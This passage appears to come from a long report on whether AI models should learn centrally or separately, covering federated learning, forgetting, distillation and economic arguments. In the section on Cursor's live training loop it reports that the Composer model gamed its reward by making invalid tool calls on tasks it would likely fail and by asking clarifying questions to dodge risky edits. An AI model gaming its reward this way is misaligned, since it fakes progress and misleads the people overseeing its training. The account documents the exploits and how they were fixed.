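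Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, argued more broadly in his talk *Build an Ecosystem, Not a Monolith* (2023) that a distributed community should build specialist models and keep improving them, much as programmers maintain open-source software. The technical problems he listed included choosing the right model for a task automatically, merging models to combine their abilities, and passing on changes to a model efficiently.

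Drexler, who favours pooled learning for fleets that do similar work, wants to keep different functions separate in a larger system. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023) he describes a system in which some models generate proposals, others criticise them and others carry out the plans that people select. One company could own all these specialist models. Ownership is distributed only if different parties control the models and can offer their services through more than one router.

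### Federated learning

In federated learning the data stay with the participants, so the coordinator needs a rule for combining what their copies of the model have learned. H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the standard rule, federated averaging, in a 2017 paper. After each round of local training, the coordinator averages the weights that the participants return, giving more influence to participants with more examples.

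For three participants, the formula for any one weight is:

w(new) = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + (n₃/n) × w₃

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the values that the three participants return, n₁, n₂ and n₃ are their numbers of training examples, and n is the total. Suppose three independent hotels start with a weight of 0.50:

| Hotel | Examples | Share of the total | Weight after local training | Contribution to the average |
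|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Shared model | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 0.56 |

The coordinator repeats this calculation for every weight in the model. Hotel A's copy moved furthest from the starting point, but A has only a tenth of the examples, so the shared weight moves only from 0.50 to 0.56. An unweighted average would have moved it to about 0.63.

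If A had seen more of an unusual situation, the others benefit a little from its experience. But if A is a ski resort and C is an airport hotel, the right answers for them may differ, and 0.56 may suit neither. A can then fine-tune the shared model on its own correspondence to get a local version again. Federated learning therefore works best where participants face similar cases but have reasons not to pool their records, such as hospitals that read the same kind of scan.

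In federated learning, every participant has to receive and return the whole model in each round, unless it compresses the changes. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. Hospitals can manage transfers of this size but phones can't, and on phones federated learning has mainly been used for small models, such as those behind keyboard suggestions. The returned weights can also reveal something about the records used in training, even though the records stay with the participant. Cryptographic methods can reduce this risk by letting the coordinator see only the combined result.

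### Models that independent parties train together

The INTELLECT training runs combine contributors' computing power rather than their private experience. Prime Intellect published the 10 billion weights of INTELLECT-1 for anyone to use. Its 2025 successor, INTELLECT-2, has 32 billion weights and divides the work differently. Contributors' machines generate attempts at mathematics and coding problems, and a separate group of machines uses the scored attempts to update the model. This suits slow connections, because a machine can work on a problem for a long time without exchanging data. But INTELLECT-2 began from QwQ-32B, an open model trained by Alibaba's Qwen team, so much of its ability comes from conventional training by one company.

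Protocol Learning, a proposal from the company Pluralis, addresses ownership by having each contributor's machine hold only a slice of the model. No contributor could then leave with the whole model, as they could with data parallelism, where each has a full copy, and contributors could earn a share of the income from the model's use. The machines would have to exchange intermediate results throughout training, which is hard over ordinary internet connections. Spreading a model this widely would also make it difficult to withdraw.

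Both approaches mainly address who may build and control a large model. The contributors usually train on a shared dataset, so the finished model may contain nothing they learned from their own work. A group of hotels could join such a project to avoid depending on one supplier, but would still need a separate loop, or federated learning, to teach the model about hotels.

### The advantages of learning separately

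One reason to train models separately is that tasks can interfere with each other, as in catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model had a single weight, which worked best at 2 for questions about spa bookings and at 6 for questions about parking charges. One model trained equally on both would settle at about 4 and do neither job well, whereas two models could each use the right value. Further training of the spa model would leave the parking model unchanged. Real models, however, have billions of weights and can often learn to treat the two kinds of question differently. Some tasks also help each other, as Drexler's example of children in playgrounds suggests, and separate models lose that help. Specialisation is therefore most attractive when the tasks have little in common.

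A second argument for separate models is that small ones cost less to run. Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours, so a company can add or correct a behaviour overnight. They concede that central supply also saves money, because it is easier to keep a general model's machines busy than a specialist's. They also concede that estimates often leave out the cost of setting up the machines and paying people to maintain them.

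Suppose a small model costs a twentieth as much per request as a large one when both run without pause. If the hotel's machine sits idle 95% of the time and the supplier's never does, the hotel pays for 20 hours of machine time to get one hour of work, and the saving disappears. Several specialist models can share one machine to reduce idle time, and newer software makes that easier. Belcak and colleagues say "the jury is still out" on whether the lower running cost of small models will outweigh the cost of idle machines. They also think habit slows the adoption of small models, since investors have put an estimated $57 billion into infrastructure for serving large ones.

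Separate learning can also keep data with its owners. A hospital or law firm may have legal duties that prevent it from sending records to a central learner, and a hotel may not want its competitors to learn, through a shared model, how it fills rooms in quiet months. The amount of protection depends on the design. A company that owns its learning loop but rents the general model still sends its requests to the supplier, unless it runs an open model on its own machines. The records that Belcak and colleagues would collect to train specialists could also leak customers' information, so their second step is to remove it.

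The last argument is that separate learners may keep different values and methods in use. Belcak and colleagues expect that if more organisations can afford to develop models, the models will reflect a wider range of perspectives, with less risk that all of them share one bias. Sutskever reaches a similar view from economics. In the last third of his 2025 interview with Patel, he expects companies to specialise, by analogy with evolution, in which competitors settle into different niches. He applies the same idea to research, where several agents competing on one problem each have a reason to try an approach the others have not taken.

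Sutskever also says this variety is scarce today because companies train their models on much the same data in the first and longest stage of training. Differences start to appear mainly in the reinforcement learning that follows. So if a thousand hotels fine-tuned the same open model, each would own its model, but the models might still share most of the original's tendencies and blind spots. To get more variety, the hotels would need different base models, or enough training of their own to outweigh what the models share.

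### Hayek's argument from local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* gave a more general reason to leave decisions with many separate parties. It was part of a long dispute over whether a central authority could run an economy. Ludwig von Mises had argued that planners could not allocate factories and machines efficiently without real market prices for them, and that such prices required private ownership. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself.

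Hayek objected that no board could have that information. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is scattered among millions of people. A shipper makes a living by knowing which vessels will sail half empty, and a merchant by knowing where to find surplus stock when supplies fail. Such facts change before a central office can collect them, and people often cannot put what they know into words. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to people who know the local circumstances.

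People on the spot also need to know something about everyone else, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, even if none of them has heard that a mine has closed. He was therefore defending local decisions coordinated by a shared signal, rather than decisions made in isolation.

A hotel's staff know, for example, that the lift is out of order and that the regular in room 12 dislikes being asked about his stay. A central AI model that updates once a day would learn about the lift too late. But such facts may not need a separate model, because the hotel could keep them in a database and supply them to a central model with each question, as memory features already do. Hayek's argument favours separate learners most strongly for skills that people learn on the job and cannot write down, such as judging when a complaint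 calls for a refund and when for an apology.

### The reply that AI can move local knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI weakens both of the obstacles Hayek saw, because it can turn local knowledge into something a central office can own and greatly increases how much information the centre can process. They are writing about transformative AI, by which they mean systems that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Hitzig has an interest to declare here too, since the slides for their workshop talk list her at OpenAI as well as at Harvard.

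They describe three ways in which knowledge becomes transferable. AI digitises what people have already written down. It extracts unwritten know-how from recordings of work, such as call transcripts or vehicle data. And it finds patterns that no person had noticed. Walmart's head office, for example, can now find a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream in the sales data, when once only a local shopkeeper might have known about it.

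Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each café has physical assets, such as its ovens. The parties act in three stages:

1. They decide whether the managers or headquarters will own the assets.
2. Each party invests effort that no contract can fully specify. A manager might learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat.
3. The parties produce something together and divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. This rule considers every order in which the parties could join and gives each party the average of what it adds.

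Ownership affects effort because it determines what a party could earn without the others. A manager who owns her ovens can profit from knowing local tastes even if she falls out with the chain. If the chain owns the ovens, she can't profit from that knowledge on her own, so she has less reason to acquire it.

In Hayek's case, only the manager can hold the local knowledge, and the ovens are useless without it. If headquarters owned the ovens, it would have no extra reason to invest, and the manager would have less reason to. The model therefore always favours local ownership in this case.

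If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own it together with the ovens, and the result depends on two numbers. Coordination, λ, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. Autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value, without the coordination gain, that she could obtain alone with her own café. The Shapley value gives a weight of one-sixth to what she and headquarters can do as a pair, and one-half to what she can do alone. Her incentive is stronger under central ownership if

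λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get 40% of the value alone, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 2.2. If she could get nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough. Central ownership can also be better when λ is lower, because owning the assets always gives headquarters more reason to invest.

A second version has N managers and a headquarters that can process the information from only K of them. The condition becomes

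λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In an example with 11 cafés, each manager could obtain half the value alone. If headquarters can keep track of only one café, central control is better only if coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 17.6. If it can keep track of all 11, a factor of 1.6 is enough. AI that can process more information, faster, therefore strengthens the case for central control in their model.

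The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on the coordination gain. In the talk, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) used a simpler version with one entrepreneur, one headquarters and no separate coordination gain. In that version, transferable knowledge makes central ownership possible but does not make it better, and the right owner is the one whose additional effort is worth more.

For AI, the most important assumption is that the managers cannot cooperate without headquarters. Some distributed designs exist to make this cooperation possible. Three independent hotels that train a shared AI model by federated learning gain from each other's experience while keeping their buildings, records and right to leave. A theoretical model that rules out such agreements cannot show that a merger would do better.

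The case for central ownership also depends on who counts as headquarters. A hotel chain is local compared with Microsoft or OpenAI but central to its own receptionists, whose know-how Nadella's learning loop would record. The case may therefore hold within the chain but fail for the company that supplies its model. The chain has to coordinate bookings across its hotels, but it has no similar need to coordinate with a law firm that rents the same general model. The supplier would need some other reason to own both firms' knowledge, such as lessons from one kind of work that improve the other.

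The historical evidence comes mostly from inside companies. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and within a few years its system was generating restocking orders for each one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. These examples show that software can move decisions away from local staff, but they predate today's AI, and small retailers lost market share for other reasons too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends do not necessarily predict the effects of more powerful systems.

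They also accept that some decisions will stay local. Machines still struggle with cases that have few examples, and a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Privacy law can prevent a company from pooling data, and people may insist on a human judge or therapist. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. They also cite 2025 research in which systems of several language-model agents often failed to beat a single strong agent, as evidence that many cooperating models may not match a central one. This is a reason for caution about designs with a router, though it concerns how well the agents perform, not who owns them.

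Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the same technology could instead favour decentralisation. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the chapter, he points out that much unwritten knowledge is at headquarters. A café chain's head office understands marketing and supply chains, while the local routine is already in the franchise manual. If AI can pass on the head office's skills, an independent restaurant could forecast demand and manage its stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

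Goldfarb adds that AI may let one person do work that used to need a department. He cites a field experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also expects AI to spread quickly, since 40% of US adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024. But most of those people were using models that a few companies control. Control is also concentrated in Goldfarb's own examples of coordination without central decisions, Amazon's marketplace and Shopify. A seller on Amazon chooses what to stock and what to charge, but Amazon writes the marketplace's rules and can change them.

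## Can one model learn from everything and pass it on to small models?

In arguing for central ownership, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a headquarters can absorb the knowledge it collects. A central AI model would have to learn that knowledge without forgetting what it learned before, and then be distilled into small models. Researchers have made progress on both steps since 2025, but mostly with far smaller models and far fewer tasks than the design requires.

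### Why new training damages old abilities

Developers train a model by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the computer works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation covers only the examples in that batch, so it doesn't account for harm to the many other tasks that may depend on the same weights.

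Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose a model answers an old question with w₁ and a new question with w₁ + w₂, and the correct answers are 1 and 3. It starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the old answer is right and the new one is too low by 2. Both weights affect the new answer equally, so gradient descent on the new question raises them equally and stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The new answer is now correct, but the old one has gone from 1 to 2.

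With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the model would have answered both questions correctly, so it had enough capacity for both. It lost the old answer because training on the new question alone does nothing to favour values that preserve the old answer. A bigger model would not necessarily avoid this.

### Replay, protected weights and added capacity

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the batch contains both questions, training settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the only values that bring the error to zero. A central learner could hardly replay everything it had seen, because the amount of training would grow with every new task. It would have to keep a sample, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* that a limited sample may leave out rare but important behaviour. This is a problem for the central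 design, whose biggest advantage is seeing rare cases, such as the letter about a dead guest's bill, often enough to learn from them.

Another approach is to limit how much the weights that matter most for earlier tasks can change. Elastic weight consolidation does this by penalising changes to those weights. In the example, a heavy penalty on changing w₁ would mean that nearly all the change happened in w₂. After many tasks, though, changes to so many weights may be penalised that the model can learn little more.

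Sparse updates change only a small part of a model. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tests them on a model with memory layers, which contain many separate slots, and lets training alter only a few of those slots. It compares this method with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set. When taught single facts, the sparsely trained model learned more of them and lost much less performance on general-knowledge questions and school mathematics. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing models and again finds little forgetting, but the balance between learning and retention varies with the task. Both papers concentrate on facts, which a supplier can often keep in a database instead. A skill such as calming an angry guest probably involves many more weights and may not fit into a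 few slots.

He and colleagues combined replay with added capacity, in a system that partly resembles Dean's growing modules. They worked with simulated robot arms rather than language. They first used reinforcement learning to train a specialised teacher for each of 25 tasks. A single student then learned to imitate the teachers' actions, taking on five new tasks in each of five stages. They kept less than a tenth of the old demonstrations for replay, chosen to be as varied as possible. When all the experts in one of the student's layers were heavily used, the system added new ones and froze the old ones while the new ones began to learn.

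| System | Average success after all five stages |
|---|---|
| Specialised teachers, one for each task | 81.6% |
| One student with replay and added experts | 69.4% |
| A separate model for each stage | 62.8% |
| One student with replay but no added experts | 57.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 35.9% |
| One student with added experts but no replay | 28.0% |
| Ordinary training on one stage after another | 26.1% |

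The full system kept about 85% of its teachers' performance and, on average, lost no performance on earlier stages. It also outperformed the separate models, so training one system on everything did no harm in this experiment and may have helped. Adding experts without replay had almost no benefit. New modules do not protect old skills if training also changes the parts that all modules share, such as the router, and Dean's design also has shared parts.

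Before each attempt, the student received a code that identified the task. A deployed assistant would lack this help. A hotel assistant, for example, has to work out from a guest's message what kind of problem it faces. The loss of 12 percentage points between teachers and student would also matter a great deal to an operator that planned to repeat the transfer many times.

### Learning from the model's own answers

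Forgetting also depends on which answers a model learns from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares two common training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call training on a model's own current output "on-policy".

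The team trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They made dozens of versions each with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then retested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and barely changed the benchmark scores, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. When fine-tuning on mathematics, even a small gain came with a sharp loss on the benchmarks. The pattern was the same for a robot model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

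Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how much training changes a model's behaviour. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to its answers on the new task before and after training, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. This measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, and 71% in the language models.

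How much the weights had changed was a much poorer guide, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation in the digit experiment. This can happen when, as in the two-weight example, the values that preserve the old answer are further from the starting point than the values that spoil it.

The digit experiment also shows why a model's own answers are safer to learn from. The network had to indicate whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. If the network already leans towards "4" for an even image, reinforcement learning can strengthen that answer, while training on the label "8" changes the network's behaviour more than the task requires. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

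However, reinforcement learning needs a checker, and much ordinary work doesn't have one. For example, no program can reliably score a letter of condolence. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use an expert's examples instead, while still training the model on its own output. The teacher is the model with a question and an expert's answer in its prompt, and the student is the same model without the expert's answer. The student writes a reply, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, token by token. An example in the prompt can make the teacher much better than the student. On a test of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and 100% with an example.

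The team then trained one model on three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next, but self-distillation let the model keep the earlier skills while learning the later ones.

In another test, they taught the model about natural disasters of 2025 from Wikipedia articles it had never seen. The original model answered none of the questions correctly. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 80% and self-distillation to 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 80% and 98%. But a model that received the right article with each question scored 91% on the first set and 100% on the second. Changing the weights therefore gave no accuracy advantage for facts that a supplier can look up reliably.

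Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. It also depends on how well the model can use an example in its prompt. On the science questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning, while models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights did four and seven points better. This suggests that the method could work better on large models, though the researchers did not test any. Some forgetting remained. The method also relied on good examples from experts, whereas a central learner would receive mostly users' conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from conversations to future work.

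*Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical paper on self-distillation, cites both studies as having since appeared at major machine-learning conferences. The results look solid for what they cover, but three skills in a row is a very short sequence for a model meant to learn every job.

Forgetting is still a problem for large laboratories, even with reinforcement learning. Hugging Face reports that skills a model gains in one stage of training tend to fade in the next. This is why so many laboratories merge specialist models. Nvidia merged more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra. GLM-5's developers trained their model in successive stages, then used earlier versions of it as teachers to restore skills that the later stages had weakened.

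These methods show that forgetting is manageable within a planned training run, where developers know which skills they want to combine and can repeat the merge if it goes badly. A central learner would have to merge whatever its copies had learned, day after day, while people were using the merged model.

### How a small model learns from a large one

Once the central model has learned something, distillation has to transfer it to the models that people use. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary training compares these probabilities with the one token that came next in the training text, whereas distillation compares them with the full set of probabilities from the central model, called the teacher.

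The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L = −Σ p × ln q

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the text so far is "Check-out is at" and only three tokens can follow:

| Next token | Teacher, p | Student, q | Contribution to the loss, −p × ln q |
|---|---|---|---|
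| eleven | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4852 |
| noon | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2408 |
| ten | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1609 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8869 |

Even if the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would be 0.8018 rather than zero, because the teacher's own predictions are uncertain. The remaining 0.0851 of the loss is the KL divergence between the two models, the same measure that predicted forgetting.

Training adjusts the scores from which the student calculates its probabilities, each in proportion to p − q. It therefore raises the score for "eleven" by 0.2 units and lowers the scores for "noon" and "ten" by 0.1 each. If the student had only a text containing "eleven", training would raise the score for "eleven" by 0.5 and lower those for "noon" by 0.3 and "ten" by 0.2. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text because they also show that noon is a plausible time and ten a less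 plausible one.

In offline distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher has written. When it goes into service, however, it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. If it writes "Check-out is at ten", it is in a position that the teacher's texts rarely contain, and one error can easily lead to others. On-policy distillation deals with this by correcting the student on its own output:

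1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher calculates its own probabilities at every position in that answer.
3. Training compares the two sets of probabilities at each position and adjusts the student.
4. The student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The student learns what the teacher would do after "ten", which might be to add a correction. Developers often make this comparison with the reverse KL divergence, Σ q × ln(q/p), which gives the most weight to tokens that the student favours. In the example it comes to 0.0920.

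Shenfeld and colleagues tested how much step 1 matters by distilling from the same teacher in different ways on the tool-use task. Training on the teacher's stored answers worked better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but not as well as correcting the student's own answers.

On-policy distillation can also take little compute, because the student gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for the whole attempt. Hugging Face cites Qwen3's developers, who reported that teaching their small models this way used about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. The full method needs the teacher's probabilities, which the teacher's owner always has, but a rival that distils the model without permission may have only its text.

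### When a better teacher stops helping

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) aimed to predict how good a student a given teacher can produce. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of text. They judged each model by its average loss on real text, where lower is better.

For a model that learns in the ordinary way, they use the formula

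L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants fitted to experimental results. As the amount of data grows, B/D^β shrinks towards zero but A/N^α stays the same, so more training cannot remove the part of the loss that comes from a model's small size.

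Distillation does not raise the limit on a small model's performance either. Busbridge and colleagues found that with enough data or computation, ordinary training always catches up. A good teacher model only helps the small model approach its limit sooner.

Their formula for a distilled student's loss adds the teacher's own loss to a gap that reflects how well the student can imitate the teacher. As the teacher improves, its loss falls but the gap widens, because a more capable teacher is harder to imitate. In an invented example, a teacher with a loss of 2.6 and a gap of 0.3 gives a student with a loss of 2.9. A better teacher, with a loss of 2.4 and a gap of 0.4, gives a better student, with a loss of 2.8. But if the teacher's loss falls to 2.1 and the gap widens to 0.8, the student's loss rises back to 2.9. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap.

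An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the student's size determines the best size for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size matters only because it affects the teacher's loss, and that the turning point depends on how well the two models can learn, which includes how much data each has had. When the budget had to cover both training and running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student.

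A very large central model may therefore be a poor direct teacher for a model that runs on a phone. The supplier could first distil a medium-sized model and use that as the teacher, but some capability might be lost at each stage. This problem would recur in every round of Dean's module cycle.

The central design does better on computation. If a company has no teacher and wants only one small model, Busbridge and colleagues advise it to train that model directly. Distillation saves computation when a teacher already exists or will serve several purposes, provided the student's training budget is not too large. In the central design, the teacher would exist anyway and could teach thousands of students.

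These results come from general English web text, so they show how much a small model can learn across many subjects, but not how well it can do one job. A model that only handles hotel bookings doesn't need to predict chemistry papers, and may match a far larger model at handling bookings. The study also didn't separate facts from skills, so it doesn't test Patel's guess that skills take up much more room.

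The small deployed models in Dean's design could therefore be good specialists, but none could contain everything the central model had learned. If a guest asked the booking assistant about a drug interaction, it would have to pass the question to a larger model.

### Cursor's live learning loop

Before Composer, Cursor used live feedback to train its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is

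0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. Training therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next update. It wanted this to be quick because the method works properly only on data from the current version.

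The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. This makes the product less distracting, but it is a more modest kind of learning than acquiring a new skill.

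The five-hour cycle for Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks, also produced small gains. Jackson and colleagues tested Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company published these figures itself, without margins of error. They come from real users, so they are more informative than a benchmark score, but they do not show how long such gains would continue.

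Cursor also found that training could raise the reward without improving the work. Composer often has to call other software, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

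The second exploit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer lost no points for code it didn't write. It started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Some clarifying questions are useful, so no single conversation would have revealed the problem. Cursor noticed it by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward before the rate collapsed.

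Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users are trying to get things done and will react badly. This is plausible for programming, where bad code often fails quickly, but less convincing where the user cannot judge the answer. If a hotel rewarded its assistant for satisfied guests, the assistant might learn to grant every refund, and guests would not complain.

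A model that learned every job would face difficulties that Cursor mostly avoids. Composer's users usually react within an hour, whereas a lawyer may learn only years later that a contract was badly drafted. Jackson and colleagues already expect feedback to become slower and less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks, though they think each piece will be more informative. Every occupation would also need its own reward and someone to watch for exploits. Cursor found two exploits in one product, in a field it knows very well.

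Composer also doesn't need to be good at much besides software engineering. According to Sequoia Capital's account of its development, a model's weights have a finite capacity, and Cursor devotes all of Composer's to software engineering. Few customers would mind if live training made Composer worse at poetry. Cursor tests each version for regressions before release, but a universal model would need such tests for every job it did.

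Most of Composer's knowledge came from its open base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the base for Composer 2.5 was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The live loop therefore refines a capable model that another company trained in the conventional way. So far, the loop is evidence that a supplier can improve a product several times a day, but only weak evidence that a model could learn a new profession this way.

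Live training also responds weakly to rare cases. Its signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress. In the earlier example of 10,000 hotel assistants, five of the 500,000 daily cases concern a guest who has died. They would make up 0.001% of a day's training data, so an update averaged over all the cases would barely reflect them. A supplier could give them more weight, but it would first have to recognise that they were important.

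### Whether present methods are enough

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build systems that keep learning while in use. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed accepts that Tab and Composer are examples of continual learning, but he considers the method inefficient because it needs a large batch of data from many users. A system with a single stream of experience has no such batch, and if it updates all its weights after each example, it damages what it has already learned. Javed calls this "absolutely an algorithmic gap".

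Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", and proposes two changes. The first is to give every weight its own step size, which determines how far the weight moves in response to an error. The system would learn these step sizes as it went along, and most would become tiny. In the two-weight example, if w₁'s step size were one-hundredth of w₂'s, training on the new question would raise w₁ by only about 0.02, and the old answer would be 1.02 instead of 2. It is hard to discover which weights should move slowly when there are a trillion of them.

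The second change, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights to the network. A network normally has random weights only at the start, and Sutton argues that training gradually uses up the variety they provide. The new units add variety for later learning. Sutton's group published the algorithm in *Nature*.

Javed does not think a developer could apply these methods to an existing language model. The model would have to learn its step sizes from the beginning, along with everything else, so someone would have to train a new foundation model. He expects any such model to perform worse than current ones at first, and thinks the large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. Sutton hopes to have the combined method working in the next couple of years. He and Javed have not yet shown that it works at the scale of a leading language model, so calling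 the problem "curable" is still a forecast.

The experiments with on-policy training suggest otherwise, since they reduced forgetting in ordinary pretrained models without a new learning algorithm. But they used prepared tasks and many examples, so they do not answer Javed's objection about learning from one event at a time. In fields with quick and reliable feedback, current methods may be good enough for an operator that can collect data for a few hours, train on it, test the result and release it. Nobody has demonstrated a method that lets a model learn a new job from a handful of experiences, as a person would.

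The need for large batches gives central learners an advantage over small ones. A supplier with millions of users can fill a batch in hours, while a single hotel whose model learns only from its own guests would take much longer. If Sutton and Javed succeed, that hotel could teach its own model directly and would have less reason to pool its experience. Javed himself would like to teach his own version of a model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

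Both men also doubt that one mind could ever learn everything. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any system inside it, partly because it contains other systems just as complex. Each system must therefore rely on approximations that suit its own part of the world, and keep revising them. The two men expect many minds that share one design but learn different things from different experiences. Their argument rules out a model that knows everything, but a central learner could know far less than that and still do most of the jobs customers would pay for.

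## Does pooled experience give one supplier a lasting lead?

If live training needs large batches of data, the supplier with the most users can improve its model fastest, and a better model should attract still more users. Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Satya Nadella in the November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. As he had with Sutskever, Patel imagined copies of one model learning every job and merging what they learned. In that scenario, the model's owner would keep extending its lead, and Microsoft could no longer expect to swap one supplier's model for another's.

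Nadella accepted the reasoning. If a single model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and kept learning, he said, "that's game set match and you shut shop." But he did not think the market was heading that way. Customers were using several models, especially for coding, much as they use different databases for different purposes. He expected continual learning to produce some network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, but not in every field, country and type of customer at once.

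Earlier in the interview he gave two more reasons. He thinks there will always be a fairly capable open model, and that a company that has done all the hard work on a leading model may find that a single copy could make that model a commodity. He also thinks that anyone who has the data needed for a particular job can train an open model on it, an idea he developed in his June 2026 essay on companies' own learning loops.

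But Nadella was describing a market of mostly frozen models, while Patel was asking about one in which a model keeps learning from its work. Several frozen models can easily share a market because none of them improves much through use, so their coexistence is only weak evidence against Patel. His argument depends on how much a model gains from extra experience and on whether rivals can get the same gains another way.

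### When learning from customers protects a supplier

Google Maps predicts traffic better when more people drive with it, so each driver benefits from the other drivers' data. A Nest thermostat mostly learns the habits of one household. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright call the first across-user learning and the second within-user learning.

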